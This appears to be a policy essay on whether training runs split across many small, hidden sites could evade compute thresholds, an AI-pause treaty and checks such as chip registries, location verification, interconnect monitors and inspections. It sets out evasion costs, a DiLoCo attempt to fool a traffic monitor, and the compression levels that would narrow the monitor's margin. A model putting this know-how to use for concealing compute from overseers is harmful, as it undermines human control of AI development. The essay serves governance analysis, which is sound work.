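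No developer that was free to build a single site would choose the design of the $3.8 billion run. It performs no more operations than the $441 million run, although it has many times more hardware. Its sites exchange updates much more often, which limits drift and raises η, but the chips are apparently idle most of the time, waiting for data. The same money would buy about 75,000 H100s. In one data center, at 40 percent utilization with 8-bit numbers, those chips would perform nearly 4 × 10^27 operations in two years, or about 180 times the split run's quality-adjusted compute.

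Breaking the law would cost less than the headline figures, because the EU and California thresholds also count the operations that splitting the run wastes. The $91 million run performs 8.1 × 10^25 operations, so about $110 million of similar hardware would pass 10^26, and about $11 million would pass 10^25. But the $110 million run would produce a model no better than one trained efficiently with less than 10^25 FLOP. The last column of the table is therefore the relevant one for a regulator who cares about what the model can do.

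### Could such a run match a frontier model?

The simulation's results don't support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models" on hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. The largest run in the table is equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about the same as the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much, and GPT-6 Astra nearly 50 times as much.

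Rahman considers χ too pessimistic for moderate overtraining, which developers often choose anyway. But the $3.8 billion run goes far beyond moderate overtraining, using 51 times the recommended amount of text. Even without χ, the run would count as 10^26 FLOP. That equals the upper limit Anthropic gives for most of its 2026 models, but it is a fifth of Grok 4's compute and a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's.

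The $3.8 billion run costs more than 120 times as much as the $31 million run but provides only 3.3 times the quality-adjusted compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. At the costs above, sites of 16 H100-equivalents are a poor way to reach the frontier, but this conclusion does not extend to larger hidden sites.

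The results are much more worrying if a treaty stops the frontier from advancing. If the law banned all training above 10^24 FLOP and most developers obeyed, the $31 million run would be equivalent to more than six times the legal maximum, and the $3.8 billion run to 21 times. Better training methods would also let a developer train a stronger model than GPT-4 with the same compute. Rahman's conclusion is therefore reasonable if the treaty has stopped legal progress for some years, but not for the frontier of 2026.

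### The two-year run

The simulated runs last 740 days, far longer than developers train today. Rahman takes this limit from an Epoch AI model of how long a training run is worth continuing. If chips, algorithms and budgets are all improving, a developer that starts later can overtake one that started earlier. The longest sensible run is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three rates are the continuous yearly growth of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and investment. Rahman assumes that the treaty would slow these to 6, 50 and 3 percent a year. Their natural logarithms, ln(1.06) + ln(1.5) + ln(1.03), add up to 0.49, and 1 / 0.49 is about two years. At today's growth rates, the same formula gives 4.5 months. Epoch AI leaves out growing budgets, because developers can add new chips during a run, and gets about nine months.

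The three headline runs in the table would all fall below their targets if they lasted six months instead of 740 days. The same hardware would do only about a quarter of the work, so the $31 million run would reach 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25. Rahman's statement that even six-month runs would exceed the relevant thresholds "by wide margins" is therefore wrong for the runs in the table.

The table shows roughly what a six-month run would cost. The simulated efficiency doesn't depend on the length of the run, so reaching 10^25 FLOP in six months takes about the same hardware as reaching 4 × 10^25 in two years. It would therefore cost slightly more than the $441 million run, or about 14 times the headline cost. A six-month run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around $8 million. One of 10^26 would cost about $20 billion, if costs keep rising as they do between the simulation's two largest runs.

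This matters most for the EU and California thresholds, which apply while AI is advancing quickly. A developer subject to them would have little use for a model that took two years to train. Two-year runs make more sense under a treaty, but a treaty would also bring more inspections, and a longer run gives inspectors and whistleblowers more time to expose it. Rahman acknowledges this and expects some developers to accept the risk of being caught, because a faster run needs more sites and more money.

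### Data and extrapolation

The simulation assumes that the developer never runs out of good text. Rahman estimates that the largest runs need "tens of trillions" of different tokens, already more than developers have collected from the open web. That estimate is too low for the $3.8 billion run, which trains a model with 180 billion parameters and therefore uses more than 230 trillion tokens, by the formula FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion. A developer without enough text would have to repeat it, and the model would learn less from each repetition, so the run would probably be worth less than 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The shortage would be smaller for the $31 million run, which needs about 28 trillion tokens.

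The efficiency factors are also uncertain. Rahman fitted them to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. The simulated models are 10 to 300 times larger, and the largest runs use up to 250 times as many replicas. This extrapolation weakens the results much more in some rows than in others.

The 10^24 result is the most secure because it needs only two replicas, and Google found almost no penalty with two replicas at 10 billion parameters. The simulation assumes a 20 percent penalty, so the true penalty may be lower. Covenant-72B was trained with about 17 replicas at half that compute.

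At 10^25 FLOP, the run has 34 replicas, about twice as many as in the experiments behind the simulation. With its efficiency factor, it needs 2.7 times as much compute as a single site would. Horoi and colleagues measured a factor of 3.3 for plain DiLoCo with 32 replicas of a much smaller model. Since larger models usually lose less efficiency, 2.7 is plausible and perhaps too high.

The 10^26 result has no comparable support, because it relies on thousands of replicas, each shared between sites, and nobody has trained a large model that way. Rahman found that, with 2,000 sites and eight stages per replica, more cautious assumptions about compressing activations between sites cut quality-adjusted compute by 49 percent. Rahman expects the extrapolations to be pessimistic overall, and new methods could improve on them. Researchers fitted the constants in the Chinchilla law to models trained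 with at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which adds an error that could go in either direction.

Covenant-72B appeared after Rahman had built the first version of the simulation, and partly tested it. Its chips were busy nearly all the time, as the simulation predicted, and its updates tolerated far more compression than the 16-fold Rahman had assumed. Rahman also treats Covenant-72B's benchmark scores as support for the predictions about quality, but that evidence is weaker because there was no controlled comparison.

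### Could purchases on this scale stay secret?

A simulation can show that the hardware would work, but not that anyone could buy and run it unnoticed. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that doing so unnoticed would be very difficult. In the article, the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about distributed training overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for a frontier run, even across several locations, and a government could track their chip purchases. Anyone else would need a lot of money, suitable sites and chips that are in short supply. According to the article, each data center would still be too big to hide, and connecting small ones would require large, visible fiber projects.

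The points about buildings and fiber hold only if a split run needs large sites and very fast links. They don't apply to Rahman's scenario, where the simulated sites are small and use ordinary internet connections. The argument about money and chips is stronger, but it depends on the size of the run. Few companies could spend $3.8 billion on AI hardware, but a great many could spend $1.6 million, and a purchase of that size would look like thousands of others.

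Records of who owns the world's chips are also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures, which list owners for 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. Much of the remaining 4.5 million belongs to smaller companies that researchers could probably identify. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million would still have no known owner. The $3.8 billion run would use about 75,000, or 7.5 percent of that million, and the $31 million run would use fewer than 600.

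Chip smuggling offers some evidence on large secret purchases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Even the lowest figure is almost four times what the $3.8 billion run would need. The same page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

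The sums in individual cases are similar to the simulated costs. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) describes a March indictment that accuses three people of helping to divert at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In October, US prosecutors charged the owner of a California technology company with smuggling more than $300 million worth, according to *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (Department of Justice, 2026). These are allegations, and neither source reports a court ruling on them.

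These cases give both sides some support. Investigators and journalists found traces, as Transformer's argument would predict. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified diverted chips using only public records, though it expects the true number to be higher than it found. It also describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. The size of those purchases is public, but the company's ultimate owners are hard to establish. A regulator may therefore learn that someone has bought many chips without learning who will use them.

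Discovery can also come too late. Stenlund (2026) reports in *Man åtalas i Nvidia-härva* that the exports in the California case allegedly took place in 2023 and 2024. The arrest came at least 21 months after the last of them. If a developer had started a two-year run on those servers right after the last export, the run would have been almost finished by the time of the arrest. A six-month run would have ended long before.

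Smuggling is an imperfect comparison because a smuggler can hand over the servers and leave, while a developer has to keep them operating for the whole training run. The smugglers also only had to get past export controls, but a developer under a treaty would have to avoid the attention of its own government and any other government that was looking.

Staffing is a further difficulty, because any technician could report the operation. Rahman cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B, in which 16,384 chips had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 75,000 chips would have about 36 failures a day. Training could continue without the failed machines, and a restart might fix some of them, but technicians would have to keep visiting thousands of addresses. The $31 million run would have a failure about once every four days, which a small, trusted team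 could handle.

Rahman agrees with much of this. The paper calls purchases of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars "easily detectable when done by private entities in market economies", and describes the extra cost of splitting as unattractive today. In an earlier MIRI blog post, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), Rahman judged it "highly unlikely" that a developer could keep such an operation secret, but assumed that governments would already have registered most existing chips and would reward whistleblowers and inspect suspicious sites.

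The remaining disagreement is mostly about which runs matter. Transformer's article is about frontier models, and a private company would struggle to train one this way without anyone noticing. Rahman is also concerned with a ban at 10^24 FLOP, where two sites and $1.6 million would be enough for a run. Neither the cost nor the number of staff would reveal such a run.

### Governments and private developers

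Unlike a company, a government that wanted to break a treaty could pay for hardware from secret budgets, and its own police and regulators would not be looking for the sites. Scher and colleagues suggest sting operations, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers of chips, but expect these to work against private groups rather than state projects. They still think state projects are vulnerable, since even a carefully divided one involves many people who might talk. Rahman is less hopeful and rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private developers but not against states, whose staff a foreign program can't easily reach.

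A government might not need tiny sites either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips each, if it already had the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say that one can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner tries to conceal them. They add that there is little research on what such an effort could achieve.

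Larger sites would remove most of the waste in Rahman's simulation. Fifteen sites with 5,000 H100s each would have the same 75,000 chips as the $3.8 billion run but only 15 replicas, and each site could hold a model of a suitable size. By Epoch AI's rule for the replica penalty, they would need about 1.7 times as much compute as a single site. At 40 percent utilization with 8-bit numbers, they could match Grok 4's training compute in six months and complete about 2 × 10^27 FLOP of quality-adjusted compute in two years, twice as much as GPT-6 Astra used.

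The main obstacle for a government is therefore getting the chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China is about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. American companies own far more. 75,000 chips would be a small share of those already within either country's borders, and the difficulty would be leaving them out of its declarations to the other. A country with few chips would first have to import them, and would face the same risk of discovery as a private buyer.

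## Rules and checks that do not rely on one large site

A developer that splits a training run can do without a large building, but it still has to buy or rent chips, connect them, pay for them and find people to look after them. Governments can look for any of these. Rahman rated six possible checks by how well they would work if governments adopted them and how much they would burden everyone else:

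| Check | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

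These are judgments rather than measurements. Rahman recommends all the checks except the two that involve the internet. Bandwidth caps would badly slow a training run split across sites, but to enforce them a government would have to cut ordinary customers' speeds far below today's. Monitoring ordinary internet traffic is a weak check because encryption hides the content and each site needs little bandwidth. In a simulated run of 10^25 FLOP, each site needs less than 40 Mbps, which is below the average speed of an American connection.

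### Chip registries

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip, and owners would have to report every purchase, transfer and disposal. The regulator could then add up one owner's chips, wherever they are. Splitting a run across sites makes this total larger because it wastes compute. In Rahman's simulation, a run of 10^25 FLOP split across 34 sites needs roughly 2.7 times as many chips to finish as quickly as it would at a single site.

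The lower the compute threshold, the more complete the registry must be. If it missed one chip in a thousand, about 20,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 would go unrecorded. That is well short of the 75,000 needed for the simulated run of 10^26 FLOP. But the run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 32, so the unrecorded chips would be enough for about 600 runs of that size.

No general registry of this kind appears to exist. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would create one for clusters, and MIRI expects governments to begin by finding and tracking a very large share of existing chips. That would be the hard part because records of past sales are incomplete. Older chips also stay useful for longer now that a single training run can mix hardware generations.

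A chip registry lists owners, so it does little to help detect a developer that rents chips from eight cloud companies. The registry would correctly list those companies as the owners, and only the customer records discussed earlier could link the jobs to one developer.

### Location verification

Owners can declare their chips and then move them, so a regulator needs some way to check where the chips are. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favors having a trusted server send the chip a cryptographic challenge and time the answer. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometers away by cable. Using several servers narrows the area. IAPS judged that software alone could do this fairly cheaply, and that the method would work best alongside a central registry.

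Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar view after comparing five kinds of check: inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and geolocation using timed signals. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, for *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers wanted a method that was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and timed signals qualified. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

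CSET was studying smuggling, where a regulator mainly needs to know which country a chip is in. To catch a split run, the regulator has to know which chips are working together, and for whom. Timed signals are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, 34 small sites in one city would look the same as a single data center with 544 chips. Timed signals can't show who is using a chip either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location data can therefore support a registry's count of each owner's chips, but it isn't enough to enforce a limit on clusters.

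Nvidia already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to US export officials. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the tool, but it gave no start date. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and covers more than 100,000 chips. If those chips were all B200s, they would amount to about 1 percent of the AI computing power sold through 2025. Voltgrid News says that the tool's signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, and that a well-resourced adversary might be able to fake a chip's location.

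Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of chip tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's options as inspections, company statements and timed signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them.

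The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes text that applies the requirement to chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. It would therefore not cover an American developer that divides a training run among domestic sites.

The bill was due to go into the Senate's annual defense bill in July (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Congress was still negotiating in December, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed adding a group of chip measures to the defense package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

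Tracking could also harm chip owners who have done nothing wrong. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the location feature would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. A software-only version on a few data center products is less risky than a new circuit in every chip, but any feature that has to answer outside messages raises the same concern.

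### A limit on memory

The treaty draft originally measured a cluster's size only by its computing speed, with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, a site could stay under that limit with more than three times the memory of 16 H100s, and so train a larger model. In April 2026, MIRI added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A site that exceeds either limit would have to register.

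Rahman estimates that this would cut the largest model an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model. The developer could also split each model across several sites, but the compression this requires would waste more compute.

MIRI's paper estimates that the memory limit would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by roughly 50 percent, but its earlier blog post says the limit "nearly doubles the cost" of secretly training frontier-scale models. The $31 million run would cost about $46 million by the first estimate and about $60 million by the second. A developer that can afford $31 million can probably afford either, so the extra sites matter more than the extra money. They require more leases, deliveries and staff, which create more chances for someone to notice.

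The memory limit also misses some of the runs it is meant to prevent. In Rahman's simulation, the two sites of the $1.6 million run at 10^24 FLOP comply with it, and so do the thousands of sites in the runs at 6.6 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The limit affects the simulated runs from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but with connections of 1 Gbps instead of 100 Mbps, the cheapest run of 10^25 FLOP complies too. The memory limit is still worth having because it closes an obvious gap and imposes little burden, but it does nothing to help enforce the treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP.

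Rahman considers the burden on others low. Servers with eight H100s and research workstations fall well below the limit, and so do rendering farms, whose graphics cards use a different kind of memory. The burden will grow if the limit stays fixed while chips improve. A server with eight B200s already exceeds the limit on speed.

### Limits on the links between chips

Governments might want some data centers to run finished models (inference) without training new ones. An interconnect limit is meant to prevent training but allow inference by capping how much data groups of chips can exchange. Copies of a model have to share what they learn during training, but each copy can answer its own users during inference without contacting the others.

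Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a prototype in July 2026 from two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and software that measured the traffic between the servers. Ordinary training sent about 1 gigabyte per second, averaged over five minutes. Answering text requests sent about 10 kilobytes per second, or 100,000 times less. Image generation sent more than text, in bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second (8 Mbps).

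Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried to evade the monitor with DiLoCo, training an 8-billion-parameter model and synchronizing the servers every 500 steps. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still flagged the run, because each exchange produced a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. They concluded that the mechanism withstands basic attempts to evade it, and called it promising.

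The four-chip test shows that the monitor can be built and that plain DiLoCo stands out against a small inference workload. The ratio of 100,000 probably isn't an accident of the small test, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin got about the same ratio when they estimated the traffic of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. But the test can't show how often a real data center would set off false alarms. Commercial inference can spread one model over dozens of chips in many servers, and the test left out scientific simulations and the many experiments that AI companies run.

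The test is even less informative about better training methods. At 1 megabyte per second, an uncompressed 16-bit update for an 8-billion-parameter model would take more than four hours to send, so a strict cap would severely slow plain DiLoCo. With as much compression as Covenant-72B used, sending the update would take less than four minutes. For a frontier-scale run, combining 500-step rounds with that much compression would cut traffic about 35,000-fold, reducing a 100,000-fold gap to about threefold. Nobody has shown that a large model would train well under that combination.

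Rahman's simulation is more encouraging for small sites. Even with heavy compression, lowering each site's bandwidth from 100 Mbps to 30 Mbps nearly quadruples the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run, to $119 million, and lowering it to 10 Mbps raises the cost much further. A cap of 8 Mbps could therefore be very effective if it applied to every site, but a developer with secret sites would not install the monitor. The cap is better suited to declared data centers, where it could stop an owner from quietly joining several inference sites into one training run.

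Even there, the prototype isn't ready for use. It runs on the owner's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". A secure version would need tamper-resistant hardware. The limit may also miss reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference, as well as methods that train only a small part of a model.

The software records the amount of traffic rather than its content, and would take an engineering team a few weeks to install. Strict enforcement would disrupt normal work, though. Loading a 70-billion-parameter model at 1 megabyte per second would take about 39 hours, so owners would need an exception for loading models, and inspectors would need a way to check what owners had loaded.

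### Whistleblowers, inspections and financial records

Whistleblower programs become more useful as a training run spreads over more sites. A single data center can operate with a small team that rarely meets outsiders, but a run spread over hundreds of sites needs people to buy, install and repair equipment at each site, and any of these people could report it. Whistleblower programs also need no new hardware.

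The usual model for whistleblower programs is that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules. The Senate passed it unanimously, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026), but the House still had to vote. The bill would not cover an illegal training run on legally bought chips, so Rahman proposes a parallel program for unauthorized training.

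The reward depends on the size of the penalty. California's SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million, so a reward of 10 to 30 percent of the maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000. That might persuade a technician, but many AI researchers earn more than that in a year and would be risking their careers.

MIRI's confidence in whistleblowers depends on the operation being very large. Its blog post describes tens of thousands of sites with technicians visiting each one, far more than the 4,706 sites in the biggest run Rahman later published. But a handful of loyal employees could look after the 34 sites of the 10^25 FLOP run.

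Inspections have a similar weakness. Rahman points to the nuclear arms treaty under which the United States and Russia could inspect each other's sites up to 18 times a year. At that rate, inspectors would need almost two years to visit 34 sites, even with every address, and the 740-day simulated run would be almost finished by then. Inspectors therefore need tips, purchase records or some other lead.

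A successful inspection of one site could expose much more of a training run than that site's share of the chips, because its equipment may hold evidence of the other sites. But closing one site would warn the operators and barely slow the run, since methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let training continue when a site drops out. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time.

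Audits also work better unannounced, because owners who know the date in advance can move the chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the Chip Security Act requires only "periodic" audits. The bill doesn't forbid surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could require them in its regulations.

Financial investigators can look for chip purchases. In *Covert Compute*, written for C4ADS, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace three routes by which restricted chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The same approach could reveal a group of companies that together buy far more chips than their businesses would need. Banks already look for customers who split payments to avoid reporting rules, and a government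 could ask them to look for split chip purchases too.

These methods work best on large sums. The $1.6 million run would not stand out, and asking banks to report every purchase of that size would burden thousands of universities, hospitals and ordinary companies.

### Do compute thresholds still work?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that decentralized training could make rules based on compute thresholds ineffective. For example, if cloud companies had to identify only customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model, a customer could stay anonymous by dividing the training run into parts that each fall below the threshold. Ball thought three or four parts might be enough.

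Ball wrote this after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. He didn't know whether a training run could span data centers with different owners or different types of chip. INTELLECT-1 has since been trained across data centers with different owners, and Google's tests with two generations of its own chips are a limited example of mixing chip types. Ball also thought the Commerce Department's customer identification rule, which contains the loophole he described, would almost certainly become policy, but it never took effect.

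His argument is strongest against thresholds that apply to one facility or provider, and much weaker against the EU and California thresholds, which count the compute used in the whole run wherever it takes place.

Ball also has an older objection that would apply even if nobody split a training run. A fixed threshold covers more and more companies as compute gets cheaper. Raising it exempts models that would have counted as frontier models a few years earlier, because developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. He points out that 18 months after GPT-4 appeared, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. Regulators can slow this down by updating the threshold, but any number they choose will soon be out of date.

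Kryś and colleagues conclude instead that export controls remain effective, because they limit the total number of chips in a country rather than their arrangement. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but it doesn't reduce how many a developer needs. Large companies can also adopt any improvement that decentralized projects discover, and they will still have far more hardware. Splitting a training run even strengthens export controls, because a country that has to train across scattered sites gets less out of each chip.

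The paper recommends that the controls focus more on the links inside a server and on the speed of chip memory, because fast links between distant machines matter less than they used to. Fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, and every replica needs it however rarely the sites communicate.

This defense holds for competition between countries, but it is weaker when the goal is to prevent a single training run. Even under strict export controls, a country has enough chips for many runs of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, and smuggling adds to the supply. Export controls also don't restrict developers in the country that imposes them.

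Jaime Sevilla, who wrote Epoch AI's study of decentralized training, takes a position between these two. He expects decentralized projects to stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade. But he says that, because of these projects, a government that watches large data centers can control only the models that are too big to train elsewhere.

On current evidence, the smallest training run that requires a large site is somewhere above the 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Covenant-72B. If a distributed network grew as large as Folding@home at its peak, that minimum would rise to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. The American laws' threshold of 10^26 FLOP would remain out of reach for such networks for some time, so watching large sites still makes sense for enforcing those laws. A treaty that bans training above 10^24 FLOP can't depend on watching large sites and would need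 a nearly complete chip registry from the start.

### Duties on developers

Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by regulating the company that trains the model instead of each computing job. The same rules then apply whether the company trained the model in one building or fifty. The EU and California laws already place their duties on developers, although they use a compute threshold to determine which developers they cover.

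The proposed FRONTIER Act goes further by using a threshold of $1 billion in AI spending. Splitting a run doesn't reduce that spending, and a company's auditors already check its accounts. But a spending threshold misses small developers. The simulated run of 10^26 FLOP, with $3.8 billion of hardware, would exceed it, while the $31 million run would fall far below it. A spending threshold therefore suits rules for frontier companies but would not work for enforcing the treaty's ban.

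A regulator still needs evidence to enforce a duty on the developer. It could require the company to declare every site and provider it used for a run, and to keep records of the model's size, its training text and the chips involved. It could then compare the declared compute with the company's chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use. A split run leaves more of these records than a run at a single site, and hiding part of it would mean falsifying several of them. The law could also make it an offense to divide a run to avoid reporting it, as US banking law does for cash transactions.

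The penalty has to be large enough to deter developers. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a model, but a fine of $1 million is less than 0.03 percent of the hardware cost of the $3.8 billion run. For an established company, damage to its reputation and contracts would probably be a stronger deterrent. A developer that intends to stay secret has no reputation to protect, and a regulator can't audit a company it has never heard of. Finding such a developer still takes chip records, informants and investigators.

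Rules for developers are harder to apply to decentralized training, because a run may have no developer in charge. Today's projects do have one, since Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Covenant AI each organized their own runs. But Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention", and that perhaps nobody could shut it down.

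Ball fears that heavy rules would push development toward such networks, much as prohibition pushed the drug trade underground. He would rather governments build institutions to cope with widely available AI than try to control who develops it. Those institutions would be necessary anyway for models below any enforceable threshold. His argument is less convincing as a reason to drop duties on the largest developers, which can't easily go underground because they need investors, customers and enormous quantities of chips.
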